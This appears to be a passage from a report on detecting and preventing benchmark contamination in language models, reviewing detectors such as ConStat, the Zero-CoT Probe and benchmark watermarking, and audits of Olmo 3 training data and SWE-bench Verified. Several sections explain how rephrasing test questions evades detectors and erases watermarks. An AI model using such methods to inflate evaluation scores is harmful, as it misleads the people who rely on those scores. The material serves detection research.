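The paper also leaves out a 2022 method by Carlini and colleagues on the ground that the work offers no new detector, although Shi and colleagues treat the method as one. This omission matters more because the method uses reference models, and only the reference-model detector, by Mireshghallah and colleagues, stayed above chance on rephrased questions. After five repetitions, it caught 7.5% of them on Mistral-7B and 7.2% on Phi-2, both above the 5% expected from guessing by more than the margin of error. It was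 also slightly above chance on Llama-3.1-8B, but its results on the two Phi-3 models were compatible with guessing.

A rate of 7.5% is useless for judging one question, but it might be enough for a whole benchmark. If all 1,000 questions of a benchmark had leaked in reworded form, the detector would flag about 75, while it would flag about 50, give or take 14, in a clean benchmark. If only half had leaked, it would flag about 62, which could easily be chance. Mireshghallah and colleagues raised their AUC from 0.90 for single hospital notes to 0.99 by pooling each patient's notes, but their model had trained on the notes verbatim, so the signal was much stronger to begin with.

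The ETH group did not test pooling, which would be difficult outside a laboratory. The tester needs a comparable clean model, and also clean questions similar to the benchmark's to set the threshold. If those questions were slightly harder than the benchmark's, the detector could flag extra benchmark questions even if none had leaked.

Accuracy is a similarly weak signal. Yeom and colleagues proved that, when answers are either right or wrong, their attack's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by exactly the difference in accuracy between training items and new ones. For Llama after five repetitions of the rephrased questions, flagging every correct answer as leaked would catch 64.0% of the leaked questions and wrongly flag 58.4% of the clean ones. That is too inaccurate to judge a single question, but a tester with enough comparable unseen questions could measure the difference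 in accuracy. *ConStat*, the group's later detector, relies on this kind of comparison.

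## Later detectors and evidence from real training data

Most of the detectors that failed in the ETH experiments look for traces of particular texts. In May 2024, three members of the group published *ConStat*, which uses only a model's test results. Dekoninck and colleagues call a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its performance on comparable questions would predict. Under this definition, a provider can't hide contamination by rewording the training data unless the model also improves on the comparable questions.

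### Predicting what a clean model would score

ConStat needs a reference benchmark, a second set of questions comparable to the first. The two sets are rarely equally difficult, so the raw scores can't be compared directly. To correct for this, Dekoninck and colleagues gave both tests to 20 other models from well-known developers. These results show which score on one test corresponds to which score on the other. The excess is then

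S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S(M) is model M's score on the original benchmark, S_ref(M) is its score on the reference benchmark, and H converts a reference score into the score that a model of the same rank would get on the original.

In the paper's illustration, the suspect model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. For the reference models, that score corresponds to 37% on the original benchmark, which is harder. The suspect model scores 72% on the original, an excess of 35 points. Subtracting its two raw scores would have given only 12. ConStat repeats the calculation on random resamples of the questions and the reference models to estimate how often chance alone would produce such an excess.

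In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned 70 versions of Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark, either in the original wording or rephrased. They excluded nine because training had ended at a sudden jump in error. Using newly written questions as the reference, ConStat detected 60 of the remaining 61, or 98%. The best rival, Shi and colleagues' test based on the least likely words, detected 71%, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on questions they knew to be clean. DPCC, the only rival that needed no such tuning, detected 16%. Because all 61 models were contaminated, this test could not measure false alarms, and the paper's evidence on those comes mainly from simulations.

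### Which comparison exposes rephrased training

ConStat can detect different kinds of contamination depending on the reference benchmark. With a reworded copy of the original benchmark, like CleanEval's, it detects only memorized wording. Detecting a model that knows the answers to particular problems, however they are worded, requires new questions of the same type. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for the four models trained on rephrased GSM8K questions.

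| Model | Training on rephrased questions | Actual gap between seen and unseen half | Excess, judged by reworded questions | Excess, judged by new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Several passes | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | One pass, mixed with other data | 20.7 | −4.5 | 25.7 |
| Phi-2 | Several passes | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-2 | One pass, mixed with other data | 6.3 | −2.7 | 6.9 |

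All four models passed the test with reworded questions and failed the test with new ones. The estimates are also close to the actual gaps.

But that gap leaves out any gain that also appears on the unseen half. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, scores rose by an average of 13 points on the seen half and 7 points on the unseen half. Those models would probably have improved on new questions of the same type too, in which case ConStat would measure an excess of only about 6 points. It would measure very little for Phi-3-small, which gained almost as much on the unseen half as on the seen half.

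A different benchmark for the same skill might reveal the rest. Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another set of math problems, and found that Microsoft's original Phi-2 had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K. They suspect that the test format caused this, rather than contamination. The model had to pick an option immediately on MathQA but could write out its reasoning on GSM8K, which Phi-2's training had emphasized. The more two benchmarks differ, the harder it is to attribute an excess to contamination.

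The group also tested popular models of the time. Mistral-7B scored 8 points higher on GSM8K than its performance on new questions suggested. Llama-3-70B had an excess of 8 points on ARC-Challenge, and Yi-34B had excesses of 5 to 7 points on two benchmarks. The three highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in May 2024 each had an excess of about 7 points on GSM8K.

None of this shows that anyone trained on rephrased test questions. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and some of the highest scores would have been partly luck. Many developers also merged existing models and kept whichever combination scored best on the benchmarks, which inflates scores even if no test question enters the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection could explain the top three's results.

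### Making the model answer without reasoning

The Zero-CoT Probe, which Lan and colleagues published in May 2026, also uses new versions of the test questions, but it makes the model answer without a chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model that can reason well will solve both a leaked problem and a new one, which hides that it already knew one of the answers. If it has to answer at once, it should do better on the leaked problem.

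The new version of the problem about Jack's stack of books gives Emily a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch. The method is the same, but the answer is 270. Learning to answer 160 to any wording of Jack's problem doesn't help a model solve Emily's.

Lan and colleagues first tried this on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers state that they trained it on GSM8K's official training questions. When allowed to reason, the model solved 95.8% of those questions and 96.2% of the versions with new numbers, so the comparison did not show that it had trained on them. Without reasoning, it solved 42.3% of paraphrased training questions and 33.2% of those with new numbers.

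The probe converts such a difference into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. If p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance, then for p below about 0.37

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p), and confidence = B / (B + 1)

A p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a confidence of only 0.71. This is an upper limit on the probability of contamination and assumes even odds of contamination before the test.

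The researchers then fine-tuned two models on six paraphrases of each question in half of a benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on olympiad mathematics, and Qwen3-8B on a mixture of physics, chemistry, business and finance. For both models, the confidence was close to 1 on the half used for training and between 0.50 and 0.64 on the other half. On a sample of 1,000 leaked olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math answered 26.7% correctly without reasoning, compared with 16.7% when the numbers in the problems were changed.

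This is good evidence that the probe can detect paraphrased training, but these models were favourable cases because their scores rose only on the questions they had trained on. When a leak also improves performance on similar new problems, as in the ETH experiments, the probe should find less, for the same reason that ConStat does.

A provider who expects the probe could also train on versions with changed numbers. Lan and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, using three paraphrases and three renumbered versions of each question, and still got a confidence of 0.99 from the model's accuracy. They argue that if such training made a model equally good at problems with unfamiliar numbers, the model would have learned to solve the problem, and the probe should pass it.

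They also audited four public models on the GSM8K test and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The table shows accuracy without reasoning, in percent. It also shows the confidence calculated from whether the answers were right and, where available, from the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Original questions | New numbers | Confidence from answers | Confidence from probabilities |
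|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 29.7 | 28.1 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500 | 34.0 | 32.4 | 0.52 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen3 | GSM8K | 27.8 | 27.1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | MATH-500 | 29.4 | 26.0 | 0.72 | above 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 55.7 | 53.0 | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 0.98 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K | 54.9 | 53.7 | 0.55 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 0.55 | – |

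The results suggest that GPT-4o had trained on both benchmarks in some form, though the probe can't distinguish original wording from paraphrase. GPT-5.1's low scores are weaker evidence that it was clean, because the researchers had only answers, not probabilities, for the two OpenAI models. Qwen2.5-Math also looks clean on MATH-500 from its answers alone, but its probabilities show a strong effect. The researchers draw no conclusion about GPT-5.1's training data.

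The probe has two other limits. It makes new versions of a question by changing numbers, so it doesn't work for history questions or TruthfulQA items. And with a closed model, the tester can only ask the model not to reason. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 complied at least 93% of the time, but Lan and colleagues expect that future models may not.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a third detector. It puts another question from the same benchmark in front of each test question. This usually makes the test question's text more probable to the model if the benchmark is unfamiliar, but often makes it less probable if the model has memorized the benchmark. The contamination score is the share of questions whose probability falls, and scores above 80% are a red flag. Training on altered MMLU questions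 also produced high scores on the originals, so rewording may not be enough to evade this method. But training on merely similar material can also raise the score. Most of the more than 40 recent models tested were well below the 80% threshold.

Wang and colleagues report in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2026) that most detection methods still do little better than guessing on contaminated models trained to reason at length.

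### Reworded test questions in real training data

The deliberately contaminated models described so far all came from laboratories, so they don't show whether reworded test questions occur in ordinary training data. In an early search for such questions, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model. They found rewordings of 21 problems from the programming benchmark HumanEval, 12.8% of the test.

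In February 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues reported a much larger search of the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train on. They searched all the data used after pretraining and a random 1% of the pretraining data. For each test question, they used a program to shortlist the training items closest in meaning and a language model to judge whether any was a semantic duplicate. They counted an item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, which includes more general problems with the same solution as well as reworded questions.

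By this standard, every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate in the training data. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same thing with different code.

The researchers call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. But the figures could also be too high. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in hand-labelled pairs, and a problem counted as duplicated if the judge accepted any one of its candidates, of which there were up to 500. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is fairly safe anyway, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. For CodeForces,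 a more cautious figure is 28%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

Olmo's developers had tried to remove test questions. Their filter would have caught 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, searches for shared strings of 50 characters. It caught 6.5% and 0.3%.

Spiesberger and colleagues then estimated how much such duplicates raise benchmark scores. From the MBPP results, they calculated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They applied that rate to MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no duplicates in Olmo's data, by writing four duplicates for each question in half of the benchmark and mixing them into 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models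 trained without the duplicates.

The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose short programming tasks have many natural duplicates, but MuSR's long puzzles had none. The experiment therefore shows what could happen to a benchmark rather than what has happened to MuSR. The result for Olmo is also less reliable than those for the two Qwen models. Olmo showed no effect on the unseen half after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

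Some of the benefit may be real skill. In a separate experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised Olmo's accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. There was no such improvement on a test related to MuSR, but Olmo did little better than guessing on that test to begin with.

The authors think the duplicates in Olmo's data are probably accidental. Many people write similar programming exercises, and developers now generate large amounts of training text by rewording existing material, so rephrased contamination can happen unintentionally. The search is not evidence that any developer practises EAL.

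### Keeping the questions out of reach

If leaks are hard to detect and filter out, benchmark makers can try to prevent them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows the need for prevention. It explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped create 18 months earlier. The test has 500 programming problems from public software projects. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

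OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. A model that has seen the solution can supply these details, while a model that is better at programming but hasn't seen it may fail. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. This exposure came from ordinary leakage from public code rather than EAL, but it had the same effect on the ranking.

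In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) responds to this case by calling for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The checks would help, but the ETH experiments suggest the second score could still be too high.

Another response is to write new questions, since a model can't have trained on any wording of a test that didn't exist at the time. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But new tests can quickly become too easy. In a later post, OpenAI reported that the best models' success rate on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that may be real progress, but a test needs replacing either way once scores approach the maximum, and results on its replacement are harder to compare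 with past ones.

Benchmark makers can also keep the questions private, since a provider can't paraphrase questions it hasn't seen. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, and calls this approach "resource-intensive". Outsiders also have to trust the benchmark maker, because they can't check private questions for errors, and OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval tests. Questions are also hard to keep secret when testing a closed model, because the tester has to send them to the company that runs it.

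*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make test questions public and still detect whether a model trained on them. Before publication, a language model rewrites the questions, choosing "green" words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A secret key and the preceding words determine which words are green at each position. A model that trains on the questions picks up a trace of this preference. To check a model, the tester feeds it the questions, records its most likely next word at each position, and checks whether more of these words are green than chance would explain.

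To test whether watermarks can reveal contamination, Sander and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on data that included watermarked benchmark questions. When training on these questions had raised a model's score on ARC-Easy by 5 points, the probability of getting a watermark trace as strong as the one detected by chance was about 1 in 1,000. Watermarking left the benchmark about as useful as before.

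The method can't protect GSM8K or any other test whose original wording is already public. According to *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a competing watermark, it also works only if the rewriting model and the suspect model split text into tokens the same way. In that paper's comparison, Sander and colleagues' test missed a leak in which each question had appeared four times in pretraining. EAL poses a more basic problem. The watermark consists of the choice of words, so a provider who has another model paraphrase the questions before training would probably erase much of it.
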